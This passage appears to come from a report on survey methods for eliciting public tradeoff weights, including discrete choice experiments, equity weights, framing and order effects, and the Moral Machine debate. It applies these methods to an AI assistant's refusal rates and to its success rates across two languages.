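The logit formula rests on the assumption that people consider every attribute and weigh them all together, but often they don't. Jiang, Street and colleagues (2025), in *How do Design Characteristics Affect Respondent Engagement?*, analysed data from 1,432 Australians who each made 21 choices between health states described with the EQ-5D-5L, a standard health questionnaire with five dimensions of five levels each. Jiang and colleagues fitted a latent class model in which the groups differed only in which dimensions they ignored.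 In standard designs, only 22% to 28% of people appeared to use all five dimensions.

Ignoring an attribute could badly distort a refusal weight. If half the respondents looked only at harmful answers, a simple logit would roughly halve the coefficient for wrongful refusals, and the weight would rise from 30 to about 60. The developer would then build a stricter assistant because some respondents had ignored wrongful refusals.

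One remedy is overlap, in which the two options in each pair have the same level on some dimensions, so people have less to compare. With overlap on two of the five dimensions, the share of people who appeared to use all five rose to between 28% and 54%, depending on the software that generated the design. But the share who appeared to ignore all five also rose in three of the four designs, in one case from 8.5% to 22.9%.

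These figures probably exaggerate how much people ignore. Jiang and colleagues assumed that everyone who considers a dimension gives it the same weight, so someone who cares only a little about it could end up in a group that ignores it. Arora and colleagues examined this problem with 404 Ethiopian health workers, who chose between jobs with different salaries, workloads and other features. In a model like Jiang and colleagues', all of the community health workers seemed to ignore salary and 70% seemed to ignore facility quality. When Arora and colleagues also allowed tastes to vary, both figures fell to zero, and workload was the only attribute that any of these workers still seemed to ignore (68%). This matters because someone who read about a day's delay and didn't mind it has expressed a preference that should count, unlike someone who never read that row.

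Researchers can also ask people which attributes they ignored. *Mode and Frame Matter* reports that about 11% of respondents from an internet panel said they had ignored the cost of the options, compared with 24% of people surveyed in another way. People may not know how they made their choices, so it is best to use such answers alongside the statistical tests. Jiang and colleagues also looked at how quickly people finished and whether they kept choosing the same side of the screen.

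Some respondents read everything but combine it in a way that doesn't fit the formula. Whitty and colleagues asked 24 staff and students at an Australian university to think aloud as they chose. Many clearly traded one attribute for another, as the method requires, and 22 of the 24 made the same choice when a pair was repeated. But one participant gave each option a tick for every attribute on which it was better and chose the option with more ticks. In a refusal survey, someone using this rule would pick an assistant with fewer wrongful refusals and shorter delays over one with fewer deaths, by two ticks to one, whether the difference was one death or 49. To detect this, researchers can include pairs that differ from each other only in the size of a gap, such as the difference in deaths, and check that larger gaps change more people's choices.

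Wording can mislead respondents. Community health workers in Arora and colleagues' study appeared to prefer a salary 20% below average to an average one. The researchers suspect that people misread "20%" as 20% more. Listing the salaries as amounts of money would have been clearer.

The last problem is that the choices have no real consequences. Carroll and colleagues point out that privacy came first in their experiment, even though people who say they value privacy keep using platforms that put it at risk. The usual check is to compare the answers with real decisions. *Consistency between stated and revealed preferences* (Lambooij, Harmsen and colleagues, 2015) did this for parents deciding whether to vaccinate a newborn against hepatitis B.

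No such check exists for a rule about strangers, because the public never sets an assistant's refusal rate. The developer could make the question less hypothetical by deciding in advance how it will use the weight and telling respondents. That might encourage them to take more care, but it would also give people with strong views a reason to exaggerate.

### What experiments about AI have measured

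The screening experiments produced weights because the options included numbers of people. Most surveys about AI have asked about principles instead. In Carroll and colleagues' experiment, a system either had a principle or lacked it. A system that avoided harm was described as "Designed with safety as a priority", while one without that principle had no description of the harm it might do, so respondents never had to decide how much more harm they would accept in return for something else.

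The coefficients can't be treated as weights because their ratios depend on an arbitrary choice of which principle to set to zero. Every system had exactly four principles, so adding one always meant leaving out another, and the analysis can measure only differences between principles. Carroll and colleagues set solidarity to zero, which gave overall coefficients of 0.144 for avoiding harm and 0.049 for freedom and autonomy, a ratio of 2.9. If they had set sustainability to zero instead, every predicted choice would have been the same, but the ratio would have been 3.9. The experiment does support a ranking of the principles and some statements about the differences between them. A developer can learn from it that people in a medical setting especially want an AI system to avoid harm, and that those applying for a loan especially want fairness.

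Political scientists study policies with conjoint experiments, which are closely related to this method. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare, and chose one proposal from each pair. The proposals differed in whether they aimed to strengthen safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international.

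Respondents chose proposals that promoted safety 12 percentage points more often than those that promoted innovation, about four times the gap for either of the other two attributes. This somewhat understates the preference, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of pairs. The overall gap implies that when the aims differed, respondents chose the proposal that promoted safety roughly 60% of the time. Respondents favored safety in all seven countries, although the difference was not statistically significant in China.

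The result is good evidence that the public leans towards safety when choosing between two broad aims. It doesn't show how much of one aim people would give up for the other, because neither aim had an amount attached. Someone who prefers safety in general might change their mind if they learned that a rule would prevent one injury a year but delay a useful medicine by ten years.

The best-known survey on how companies should moderate AI output used ratings instead of choices. In *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) asked 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans to rate the importance of four features from 1 to 7. Americans rated accuracy 6.0 and measures against harmful content 5.7 on average, while Germans rated them 5.1 and 5.3. Like the importance ratings in PRISM, these averages don't show whether people would sacrifice accuracy or measures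 against harmful content if they had to choose.

*Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* comes closer to a usable weight. Australians eligible for screening made ten choices between programmes that used AI in different ways, from assisting two specialists to replacing them. One of the six attributes was the waiting time for results, so the researchers could express the value of the others as extra waiting time, which gives an exchange rate for decisions about how to deploy AI. However, the survey described accuracy by comparing the AI with radiologists, not by the number of missed cancers or false alarms, and the respondents were choosing a service for people like themselves. A developer who wanted a weight for refusals would need to replace those descriptions with counts and ask people to answer as citizens.

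### Choices compared with written instructions

These methods would be unnecessary if people could simply write down what they want. Ellis and Huang tested how well 267 American adults could do this for a simpler kind of preference, their attitudes to financial risk. Participants made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. They then made 13 new choices, which the researchers compared with predictions by Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model. Participants had good reason to write clearly because their bonus payments could depend on the predictions.

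| Information given to the AI agent | Share of new choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The participant's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI model wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

Two choices worked as well as the written instructions only if the researchers selected them well. Questions in which one lottery was plainly better added little information, for the same reason that a survey question about refusals adds little when one assistant is better in every respect. The useful pairs had lotteries of similar value or were designed to reveal common departures from the standard economic theory of risk.

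The AI-written instructions did about as well as the choices, which suggests that words can convey these preferences but people have trouble finding the right ones. Participants' own instructions averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for the AI-written ones. When one method predicted participants' choices better than the other, only 56% of them picked the better method, which is not significantly different from guessing.

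Choices had a small advantage of three percentage points over instructions. They worked better for 46% of participants, instructions worked better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Ellis and Huang measured how well an agent predicted decisions, which is different from estimating a tradeoff weight accurately. Choosing a lottery for oneself is also a much narrower task than deciding how an assistant should treat strangers, where people may have reasons that no pattern of choices would reveal.

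A developer might therefore want to collect both choices and written instructions. It would then have to decide what the AI system should do when the two conflict, because models handle this differently. Ellis and Huang gave agents a participant's choices and instructions together. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the written instructions 67% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 followed them 49% of the time.

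## Measuring how much total benefit people would give up for a fairer distribution

The weights described so far compare different kinds of outcome and count everyone equally. A developer may also have to compare groups of people. Suppose an assistant succeeds for 90% of users who write in language A and 80% of users who write in language B, and the two groups are the same size. The developer can make only one of two updates. Update 1 would help three more of every 100 language A users, while update 2 would help one more of every 100 language B users. Update 1 helps three times as many people but widens the gap between the groups. Update 2 is better only if a success for a language B user has an equity weight above 3, meaning that it counts more than three times as much as a success for a language A user.

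Health economists often measure such weights with a kind of equity-weight survey called a benefit trade-off questionnaire.

### Seven choices between two programmes

Robson, Asaria and colleagues (2016), in *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England*, started from a 12-year gap in which the richest fifth of people could expect 74 years in full health and the poorest fifth 62. In each of seven questions, respondents chose between two government programmes or said they were equally good. Programme A always added seven years for the richest fifth and three for the poorest. Programme B always added three years for the richest, but its benefit to the poorest shrank with each question.

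| Question | Years B adds for the poorest | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| 2 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 6 | 10 | 9 |
| 4 | 5 | 10 | 8 |
| 5 | 4 | 10 | 7 |
| 6 | 3 | 10 | 6 |
| 7 | 2 | 10 | 5 |

Someone who cares only about the total prefers B in question 1, finds the programmes equally good in question 2 and prefers A from then on. Someone who chooses B through question 4 and then switches to A must find the programmes equally good when B adds between four and five years for the poorest. Researchers take the midpoint, 4.5, so this person would give up 2.5 years of total benefit for a more equal result.

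Questions 6 and 7 identify people with more extreme views. In question 6, the poorest gain three years under either programme, so the only effect of choosing B is that the richest gain four fewer years. In question 7, B is worse for both groups.

### From the switching point to a weight

To turn the switching point into a weight, researchers need a formula for how good a distribution of health is. Most use one that the economist Anthony Atkinson proposed in 1970 for incomes. It gives each group's level of health, *h*, a value of

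h^(1−ε) / (1 − ε)

and adds up the values for equal-sized groups. The inequality aversion parameter, ε, says how quickly extra years lose value as a group gets healthier. (When ε is 1, the natural logarithm of *h* replaces the formula.) With ε at 0, every year counts equally and only the total matters.

For the person who switches after question 4, programme A leaves the two groups with 81 and 65 years, and B leaves them with 77 and 66.5. If the programmes are equally good, then

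81^(1−ε) + 65^(1−ε) = 77^(1−ε) + 66.5^(1−ε)

A computer finds that ε = 5.36 balances the two sides.

The value of one small extra gain at level *h* is the slope of Atkinson's formula, h^(−ε). Dividing the slope for the worse-off group by the slope for the better-off group gives the weight:

equity weight = (better-off level / worse-off level)^ε

In this example, one more year for the poorest fifth counts as much as (74/62)^5.36, or about 2.6, more years for the richest fifth. Robson, Harlass and Brück (2026) list the results for every consistent pattern of answers, including these, in *Health Inequality Aversion and Rank-Dependent Income Weights in the Netherlands*.

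| Answers | Total years given up | Parameter ε | Equity weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A every time | −1.5 | −2.08 | 0.7 |
| B once, then equally good, then A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B up to question 3, then A | 1.5 | 2.67 | 1.6 |
| B up to question 4, then A | 2.5 | 5.36 | 2.6 |
| B up to question 5, then A | 3.5 | 10.95 | 6.9 |
| B up to question 5, equally good in question 6, then A | 4 | Infinite | Infinite |
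| B up to question 6 or beyond | 4.5 or more | None fits | None fits |

The scale is coarse at the top. The answer to question 5 alone separates a weight of 2.6 from one of 6.9. No parameter value fits people who still choose B in question 6, because under Atkinson's formula an extra year for anyone is an improvement. Infinite and missing values make it impossible to calculate an average, so researchers report the median.

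### What the national surveys found

The English survey produced 244 usable responses. After adjusting the sample to match the population, Robson and colleagues found that 81.5% of respondents would give up some total health for a more equal distribution, 15.6% favoured the rich, and 2.9% maximised the total. The median respondent switched after question 5, which gives a parameter of 10.95 and a weight of almost 7. The 95% confidence interval for the parameter runs from 10.95 to 10.95. This overstates the precision of the estimate, because the answers fall into 15 categories and resampling the data never moved the median out of its category.

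A weight this large can change a decision. Robson and colleagues apply it to two ways of reminding people to attend bowel cancer screening. Reminding everybody would gain 4,000 QALYs per 100,000 people, while targeting the poorest areas would gain 3,850. The targeted reminder is better for anyone with a parameter above 8, which includes the median English respondent. If that respondent had switched one question earlier, the parameter would have been 5.36 and the universal reminder would have been better.

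Two surveys in the United States in 2023 found similar median weights but very different levels of disagreement among respondents. In *Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US*, Shimamoto, Doran and Cookson (2026) could use only 440 of 965 responses, because most of the others switched back and forth between the programmes. Of those 440 people, 65.9% were averse to inequality and 32.7% favoured the rich. The median weight was 7.2, but only 35 people gave the answers that correspond to it. Almost two-thirds chose the same programme in all seven questions; 132 chose A and 154 chose B. The other survey, by Slejko and colleagues, admitted only people who correctly answered a quiz on how to read the graphs. In that sample, 88% were averse to inequality, about 27% chose the same programme every time, and the median weight was 6.7.

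Shimamoto and colleagues accept that the polarisation in their survey could reflect either real political division or people answering without much thought. Their data partly support the second explanation. Among people who spent longer on the questionnaire, the median weight fell from 7.2 to 3.8, and among the slowest 104 it was 2.6.

The Dutch survey examined this problem directly. Robson and colleagues let everyone finish, then checked the quality of their responses. Always choosing A accounted for 18.3% of responses in the lowest-quality group and 1.1% in the highest, while always choosing B accounted for 19.8% and 4.9%. The main analysis kept 472 of 1,101 people, whose median weight was 2.6. The strict checks excluded more older, poorer and less educated people, which is a concern in a survey about how to treat the worse-off. The researchers adjusted for age, sex and education, but they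 can't know whether the people they excluded would have answered differently after a better explanation.

Self-interest may affect the answers too. Slejko and colleagues found a median parameter of 5.97 among Americans who considered themselves better off, and 12.12 among those who placed themselves in the middle or worse-off groups. A developer asking about two languages should therefore recruit speakers of both and report their answers separately.

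### Why the parameter is less stable than the weight

The surveys started from different gaps in health, and this affects the parameter more than it affects the weight.

| Survey | Healthy years, better-off and worse-off | Median respondent's last choice of B | Parameter | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robson and colleagues, England | 74 and 62 | Question 5 | 10.95 | 6.95 |
| Shimamoto and colleagues, United States | 72 and 58 | Question 5 | 9.1 | 7.2 |
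| Slejko and colleagues, United States | 69 and 59 | Question 5 | 12.12 | 6.7 |
| Robson and colleagues, Netherlands | 74 and 62 | Question 4 | 5.36 | 2.6 |

The median respondents in England and in both American surveys gave the same seven answers. Their parameters differ only because the researchers put different starting levels into the formula. Slejko and colleagues warn that people may hardly react to the size of the gap. If so, surveys with smaller gaps will produce larger parameters, even when the public's views are identical.

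*Inequality Aversion in Health* (2025) reports a test of this on a representative Norwegian sample. Each person answered two sets of questions with different starting gaps. Pooling the 946 usable responses gave a median parameter of 3.52, but people's parameters from the two sets did not match convincingly. The formula requires a person to have the same parameter whatever the starting gap, so it may not describe the preferences of many people in the sample.

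### Other methods give other weights

McNamara, Holmes and colleagues (2019) reviewed 15 British studies in *How averse are the UK general public to inequalities in health between socioeconomic groups?* Most found some aversion to inequality, but the weights ranged from slightly below 1 to 166, and one study had an upper limit of infinity. The figure of 166 shows how the formula can exaggerate. Dolan and Tsuchiya asked interviewees about life expectancies of 78 and 73 years and found a parameter of 28.9, which gives a weight of 6.8 at those levels. To compare studies, McNamara and colleagues applied the same parameter to life expectancies of 74 and 62, which raised the weight to 166.

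Weights were generally higher when the survey described the groups as rich and poor, or by social class, than when it gave them neutral labels. All four benefit trade-off studies in the review used social or economic groups, while the discrete choice experiments and person trade-offs used neutral labels, so the effect of the labels is hard to separate from the effect of the method. The Dutch survey separated the two by asking the same people about both anonymous groups and the richest and poorest fifths. The median was the same both times, and 51.7% of respondents gave no extra priority to either income group. But the anonymous questions always came first, so some people may have just repeated their earlier answers.

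A discrete choice experiment in the Netherlands suggests that the quantity respondents are shown also matters. In *What Value Do Dutch Citizens Place on Health Interventions*, Meulman, Rotteveel and colleagues (2026) surveyed 614 adults from the same panel as the benefit trade-off survey. Respondents chose between treatments that differed in total benefit, cost, whether they prevented or cured illness, and how they divided the benefit between the richer and poorer halves of 10,000 patients. On average, people preferred an equal split. They would choose a treatment that gave the poorer half three-quarters of the benefit only if it produced about 14,300 more healthy years in total, or 1.4 per patient.

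Anyone with an equity weight above 1 for poorer people should have preferred that uneven split even without the extra years. One possible explanation is that people try to equalise whatever the question shows them. The benefit trade-off survey showed how healthy each group would end up, whereas Meulman and colleagues showed how much each group would gain, and none of their attributes described the groups' initial health. Respondents also disagreed more than the averages suggest. A statistical model divided them into four groups, of which one (27%) strongly favoured equal gains and another (24%) mainly wanted the largest total. For the assistant, people surveyed about sharing out improvements might want equal gains for both languages, which would leave the ten-point gap unchanged, while people surveyed about the resulting success rates might strongly support closing it.

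The Social Value of a QALY project allows a cleaner comparison of methods because the same 587 people in England answered both discrete choice and person trade-off questions. Baker, Bateman and colleagues (2010), in *Weighting and valuing quality-adjusted life-years using stated preference methods*, asked them about patients of different ages and with illnesses of different severity. In the discrete choice experiment, age and severity had little influence beyond the size of the health benefit. In the person trade-off, people weighted some groups up to 2.75 times as heavily as others, or up to four times when the answers were combined differently. According to McNamara and colleagues, the weight on helping someone who would die at 60, relative to someone who would die at 80, was 1.55 in the person trade-off and 0.94 in the choice experiment, where the result slightly favours the person who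 would die at 80.

The two methods therefore gave conflicting results on whether to use weights at all. Baker and colleagues say that proposing any particular set of weights could be premature, but they acknowledge that further research might never reconcile the results, and someone would then have to choose between them. Round and Paulden (2017), in *Incorporating equity in economic evaluations*, suggest that the number of attributes may help explain why this project found smaller weights than a study by Dolan and Tsuchiya that asked about fewer attributes. Respondents who have to consider several features of each patient may give less attention to each one. A benefit trade-off question contains little besides a total and a gap, so it could make equality seem more important than it would in a choice with five attributes.

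### Two languages and two measures of success

Suppose the developer borrows a parameter of 10, close to the English median. The weight for users of the second language is then (90/80)^10, or about 3.2. One more success in that language counts for slightly more than three in the first, so update 2 is narrowly better. The weight applies to each user, so update 1 would be much better if the first language had ten times as many users.

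The developer might instead use a stricter test that counts an answer as a success only if it is complete and needs no follow-up question. The same assistant might then succeed for 60% of users in the first language and 40% in the second. The weight becomes (60/40)^10, or about 58, although neither the assistant nor its users have changed. Taken literally, the formula now ranks raising the success rate in the second language from 40% to 41% above raising it in the first from 60% to 100%. Respondents in the English survey did not answer any question close to this one.

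The same thing happens with real health data. In *The Apparent Discrepancy Between Social Inequality in Disability-Free and Quality-Adjusted Life Expectancy*, Skarda, Lomas and Cookson (2026) used different methods to measure the lifetime health of people in the most and least deprived fifths of neighbourhoods in England, with the same data and a parameter of 10.

| Measure of lifetime health | Least deprived | Most deprived | Weight for the most deprived |
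|---|---|---|---|
| Years adjusted for quality of life (EQ-5D-5L) | 77.63 | 66.37 | 4.79 |
| Years without a limiting illness or disability | 69.36 | 53.36 | 13.8 |
| Years in good health | 69.96 | 51.43 | 21.69 |

The last two measures count a year with a disability, or in less than good health, as zero, the same as a year dead. People in deprived areas spend more of their lives in those states, so their totals fall furthest. A pass-or-fail test of an assistant likewise scores a partly useful answer as zero. A high parameter magnifies the difference between measures. With a parameter of 1, the weights in the table would range only from about 1.17 to 1.36.

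Skarda and colleagues propose replacing the ones and zeros with the average quality of life of people in each state, and making a further deduction from the unhealthy state because illness tends to be worse in deprived areas. A developer could similarly ask users how much a partial answer is worth compared with a complete one, then give partial credit in both languages. The developer should choose the measure before calculating any weights, because otherwise it could get almost any weight it wanted by changing the test.

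### What must hold before a health parameter applies to AI

Even with a good measure, a parameter for lifetime health applies to an assistant only under demanding conditions.

Atkinson's formula depends on ratios, so the measure needs a meaningful zero and equal steps. Years of life come close to this. Success rates are less suitable, because they depend on how hard the test questions are and because the ratio of two rates near 100% stays close to 1 even when failure rates differ widely. If the assistant succeeded for 99% of users in one language and 98% in the other, a parameter of 10 would give a weight of only 1.1, even though failures were twice as common in the second language. An alternative formula, named after the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm, uses the absolute gap instead of the ratio. However, its English parameter of 0.15 is a rate per year of healthy life, and the survey provides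 no way to convert years into percentage points of success.

The method also assumes that people apply the same parameter to gaps of every size. The Norwegian results and the jump from 6.8 to 166 in the British review are evidence against this. Fang and colleagues argue that research has to go beyond a single inequality aversion parameter because people may want to spread small benefits but concentrate very large ones.

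People may object to unequal service more or less strongly than they object to unequal health. Field, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Why object to inequalities in health and wellbeing?*, asked 68 people in Britain to choose between equal and unequal outcomes for two groups on an imaginary island. When the outcome was spending money, and everyone had a good life in other respects, around half chose equality no matter how much the total fell. Fewer did so when the outcome was healthy years. Participants explained that people would notice and resent differences in money more. They found a gap in healthy years less acceptable when differences in wealth had caused it.

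Both considerations matter for the assistant. Its users rarely see how well it serves people in other languages, which makes the gap more like a gap in health than a gap in money. But people might judge the gap differently if the developer had neglected the second language than if there was less text to train on, so a survey would have to state the cause.

A short healthy life is also a much broader disadvantage than poor service from one assistant. Someone with a low figure for lifetime health has done badly in health overall, but a low success rate affects only a small part of a user's life, and that user may be rich or able to write in the other language. The public may have good reasons for giving priority to people with short lives, reasons that don't apply to users who get poor service from an assistant.

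Finally, the formula assumes that helping anyone is an improvement. In England, 27% of respondents favoured equality more strongly than this assumption allows, and some participants in Field and colleagues' study defended the same view on grounds of fairness and social cohesion. For the assistant, this view could mean withholding an improvement from speakers of the first language even if that helped no speakers of the second. A developer should ask people directly whether they would support that.

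Because these conditions are so uncertain, a developer would do better to run a new survey than to borrow a parameter. Respondents could choose between two updates. Update A would raise the success rate from 90% to 97% in the first language and from 80% to 83% in the second. Update B would raise the first to 93% and the second to 88%, with the 88% falling by one point in each later question. Someone who switched after question 4, like the median Dutch respondent, would have a parameter of about 7.8 instead of 5.4, but almost the same weight, 2.5 instead of 2.6. The developer could use that weight for this gap without assuming anything about lifetime health. To find out whether it also holds for other gaps, the developer would have to ask the same people about a second pair of starting rates, such as 60% and 40%.

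## Testing whether wording and format change the answer

A developer that asks the public for a tradeoff weight has to choose the wording, the order of the questions and the answers it will accept. Any of these choices can cause a framing effect, in which people answer differently even though the options are the same. Researchers check for this with a split-sample test. They write two or more versions of the survey, randomly assign each respondent to one, and compare the resulting weights.

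### Two wordings of the refusal question

A test for the health assistant could use these two versions.

> **Wording 1.** A million people will ask an AI assistant health questions that sound dangerous. Compared with Assistant B, Assistant A would prevent ten deaths. But it would wrongly refuse 40,000 more people, who would each wait a day to get the information elsewhere. Which assistant should the developer release, or are they equally good?

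> **Wording 2.** A million people will ask an AI assistant health questions that sound dangerous. Compared with Assistant A, Assistant B would help 40,000 more people who have a good reason to ask and would otherwise each wait a day to get the information elsewhere. But its answers would lead to ten more deaths. Which assistant should the developer release, or are they equally good?

Both wordings describe the same two assistants, and anyone who prefers A has a weight above 4,000 wrongful refusals per death. But people often react more strongly to a loss than to a gain of the same size (loss aversion). Wording 1 starts from B, so the extra refusals look like a loss, which should lower the weight. Wording 2 starts from A, so the extra deaths look like a loss, which should raise it. These effects could be weaker if people pay most attention to whatever comes first, because each wording opens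 with the gain.

Each respondent should see only one wording, because someone who saw both might notice that the questions match and repeat their first answer. The researchers then vary the number of refusals in the same steps for both groups until they find each person's weight.

Answers to person trade-offs vary widely, so it makes sense to compare the two groups' weights as a ratio. Suppose a typical answer is ten times higher or lower than the average (a standard deviation of 1 on a base-10 logarithmic scale). A test at the usual 5% significance level then needs about 170 people per wording to have an 80% chance of detecting a twofold difference, and about 1,700 to detect a 25% difference. People who would not accept any number of refusals have no finite weight, so the researchers should separately compare the proportion of such people in each group.

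If one wording gives a weight of 2,000 and another gives 8,000, the difference may be statistically significant and still have no effect on the assistant.

| Deaths if the assistant answers everyone | Weight of 2,000 | Weight of 8,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 people asking | Refuse | Refuse |
| 1 per 5,000 people asking | Answer | Refuse |
| 1 per 20,000 people asking | Answer | Answer |

The fourfold difference changes the assistant's behaviour only for questions in the middle row, where the risk lies between about 1 in 8,000 and 1 in 2,000. But even a 10% difference could matter if thousands of people asked a question with a risk close to the threshold.

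The developer should therefore decide before the survey how large a ratio it can tolerate, then check that the whole confidence interval falls within that limit. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because a small survey can easily miss a large effect.

### Changes in wording

Wittrup-Jensen and Pedersen (2008), in *An Empirical Assessment of the Person Trade-Off*, tested four versions of a person trade-off in home interviews with 580 Danish adults. Each version went to a separate random sample and covered 16 health states. Two versions compared programmes that prevented people from dying or falling ill, and the other two compared programmes that treated people who were already dying or ill.

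One version in each pair asked how many ill people would equal ten lives saved. The other used a group of 1,000 and was meant to make respondents compare a loss with a gain by thinking about how many deaths they would accept. The table counts differences significant at the 10% level, where chance alone would produce one or two per row.

| Comparison | Versions | Health states with different values |
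|---|---|---|
| Prevention or treatment | Ten lives | 6 of 16 |
| Prevention or treatment | Group of 1,000 | 11 of 16 |
| Gain or loss | Prevention | 5 of 16 |
| Gain or loss | Treatment | 2 of 16 |

(For the third row, the paper's text gives 12, but its own p-values show five.)

The prevention and treatment wordings gave different values in just over half of the comparisons, and some of the differences were large. In the ten-lives versions, the worst health state had an average value of 0.60 with the prevention wording and 0.73 with the treatment wording. At those values, saving one life is as good as protecting 2.5 people from that state, or curing about 3.8 people of it.

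Wittrup-Jensen and Pedersen first suggest that this result arose because people care more about preventing illness than treating it, and later suggest the opposite. The survey can't support either explanation, because respondents never had to choose between prevention and treatment. It shows only that they gave saving lives more weight, relative to dealing with illness, when both programmes treated people.

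This may not be a framing effect, because preventing an illness and curing it are different events, and people can have good reasons to value them differently. The two refusal wordings, by contrast, describe the same deaths and delays.

The gain and loss versions are closer to the refusal wordings, but they were a weak test of loss aversion. As printed, both describe two programmes that help people, so respondents may never have thought of the deaths as a loss. The permitted answers also differed, which could have hidden an effect of the wording. In the ten-lives versions, respondents could choose 10 or 50 people but nothing in between, so no value between 0 and 0.8 was possible. The other versions allowed values of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

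In experiments on a range of social problems, the political scientist Amy Lerman found that describing the same rates in negative or positive terms consistently affected how the public judged the problems. A survey about refusals might therefore get different answers if it reported how many people received the information instead of how many the assistant turned away.

Small changes in the structure of a question can change the answers more than softening its language. In *This Dead or That Dead*, Jakubczyk, Schneider and colleagues compared six ways of asking whether a health state is worse than being dead. Each of their 361 online participants judged nine states using three of the versions. The last column below shows what the results would mean if 20% of people answering the standard version considered a state worse than being dead.

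| Change from the standard time trade-off | Odds of "worse than dead" | Illustrative share |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a period of full health before the state ("lead time") | 2.7 times as high | 40% |
| Focuses on length of life | 1.5 times as high | 27% |
| Removes the immediacy of death | No significant difference | About 20% |
| Avoids mentioning the process of dying | No significant difference | About 20% |
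| Focuses on improvements in quality of life | Less than a fifth as high | Under 5% |

Making death less immediate or less vivid had no clear effect, but asking about improvements instead of final outcomes had a very large effect. A refusal survey could easily make the same kind of change by asking how many deaths an update prevents instead of how many occur in total under each assistant. Researchers should test that difference before they refine the description of a death.

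### Changes in order

Most surveys ask each person to value several outcomes, so earlier questions can affect later answers. *Sequence effects in time trade-off valuation of hypothetical health states* (Pinto-Prades, McHugh and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 1,197 Spanish adults. Each person valued three health states, one clearly better than the next, in one of four orders. The results below are for one of the two sets of states.

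| Health state | Average value when first | Average value when last |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the three | 0.81 | 0.92, after two worse states |
| Worst of the three | 0.59 | 0.44, after two better states |

The share of people who considered the worst state worse than being dead rose from 8.9% when it came first to 19.0% when it came after the two better states.

Pinto-Prades and colleagues propose two causes. One is contrast, which makes a health problem look worse just after a milder one. The other is that people have only a rough idea of their own values but want their answers to be consistent. Suppose someone could reasonably value a mild state anywhere from 0.50 to 0.60, and a slightly worse one anywhere from 0.45 to 0.55. If they say 0.52 for the mild state, they have to give the worse one less than 0.52, which rules out the top of its range. If they had valued the worse state first,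 they might have said 0.54 and then given the mild state a value above that.

Pinto-Prades and colleagues argue that randomising the order, the usual remedy, won't cancel out the order effects. The worst state can only follow better ones, so earlier questions always lower its value, while they always raise the value of the best state because it can only follow worse ones. Averaging the four orders in their data gives 0.87 for the best state and 0.53 for the worst, a gap of 0.34. The gap was only 0.22 when each state came first, so randomising the order widened it by about half.

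A refusal survey that asked everyone about ten-minute, one-day and one-week waits could exaggerate the differences between them in the same way. The researchers could instead ask each person about only one wait, or randomise the order and use only the first answer in the main analysis. Either approach needs about three times as many respondents for the same precision. The extra respondents may not always be worth the cost, because Pinto-Prades and colleagues acknowledge that their short survey made it unusually easy to compare states and may have exaggerated the effect.

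Randomising is a better remedy for the effects of attribute order within a question. *Valuing Health Using Time Trade Off and Discrete Choice Experiment Methods* reports that listing the dimensions of health in a different order changed their coefficients with no clear pattern. Effects without a consistent direction are more likely to cancel out.

### Forced choices and the option to treat people equally

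Some surveys make people choose between two options even if they would rather choose neither. The best-known example is the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which 2.3 million people decided whom a self-driving car should kill in an unavoidable accident. They saw pairs of accidents that varied in nine ways, including the number of victims and their age, gender and social status. Participants tended to prefer saving more people, younger people, women and people of higher status.

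Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that the experiment created some of these preferences by leaving out the option most people wanted. They randomly assigned 2,352 people in the United States and the United Kingdom to one of two versions of a simpler survey. One version asked, for instance, whether cars should kill men to save women or women to save men. The other added the option of treating men's and women's lives equally. In the first version, 87.7% chose to save the women, but 97.9% chose equal treatment in the second.

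The two results are compatible. A person who thinks gender should be irrelevant may still follow a very slight leaning when forced to choose. If most people lean the same way, a forced choice produces a large majority even if nobody cares much about the difference.

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues defended the Moral Machine, which they had created. They argued that people who wanted cars to ignore age could have ignored it when choosing, because every pair of accidents differed in at least one other way. They also objected that Bigman and Gray used the word "kill" in the first two options but not in the option to treat people equally. That option, they argued, could be described just as accurately as saying the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people".

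Bigman and Gray had anticipated part of this objection. In a second study, with 843 Americans, the third option was to decide "who to save and who to kill" without considering personal features. When the question was about gender, 92.6% still chose that option. But Awad and colleagues point out that support for the equal option fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from 585,531 Moral Machine users who had set a slider for each attribute, with equal treatment in the middle. For gender and fitness, where the original experiment had found only weak preferences, the most common setting was the middle. Users still favoured saving younger people and larger groups. The only clear reversal was for social status. People had favoured saving high-status victims in the accident scenarios but chose equal treatment on the slider. Each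 slider started at an estimate based on the user's earlier choices, which may have kept some settings close to those choices.

In a later study, *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) point out that "treat them equally" does not specify which way a car should steer. They gave 102 people a concrete rule as the third option instead: stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim. Support for impartiality between a child and an elderly person was much lower than in the earlier studies.

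| Impartial option | Share choosing it over saving the young or the old |
|---|---|
| Treat their lives equally (Bigman and Gray, first study) | 77% |
| Ignore personal features (Bigman and Gray, second study) | 61% |
| Follow a concrete rule (Paulo and colleagues) | 41% |

These were separate samples, so differences between participants may explain some of the decline. But for gender, support was still about 90% with a concrete rule. The public's objection to favouring women therefore seems to hold however the question is asked, while its view on age depends heavily on the question.

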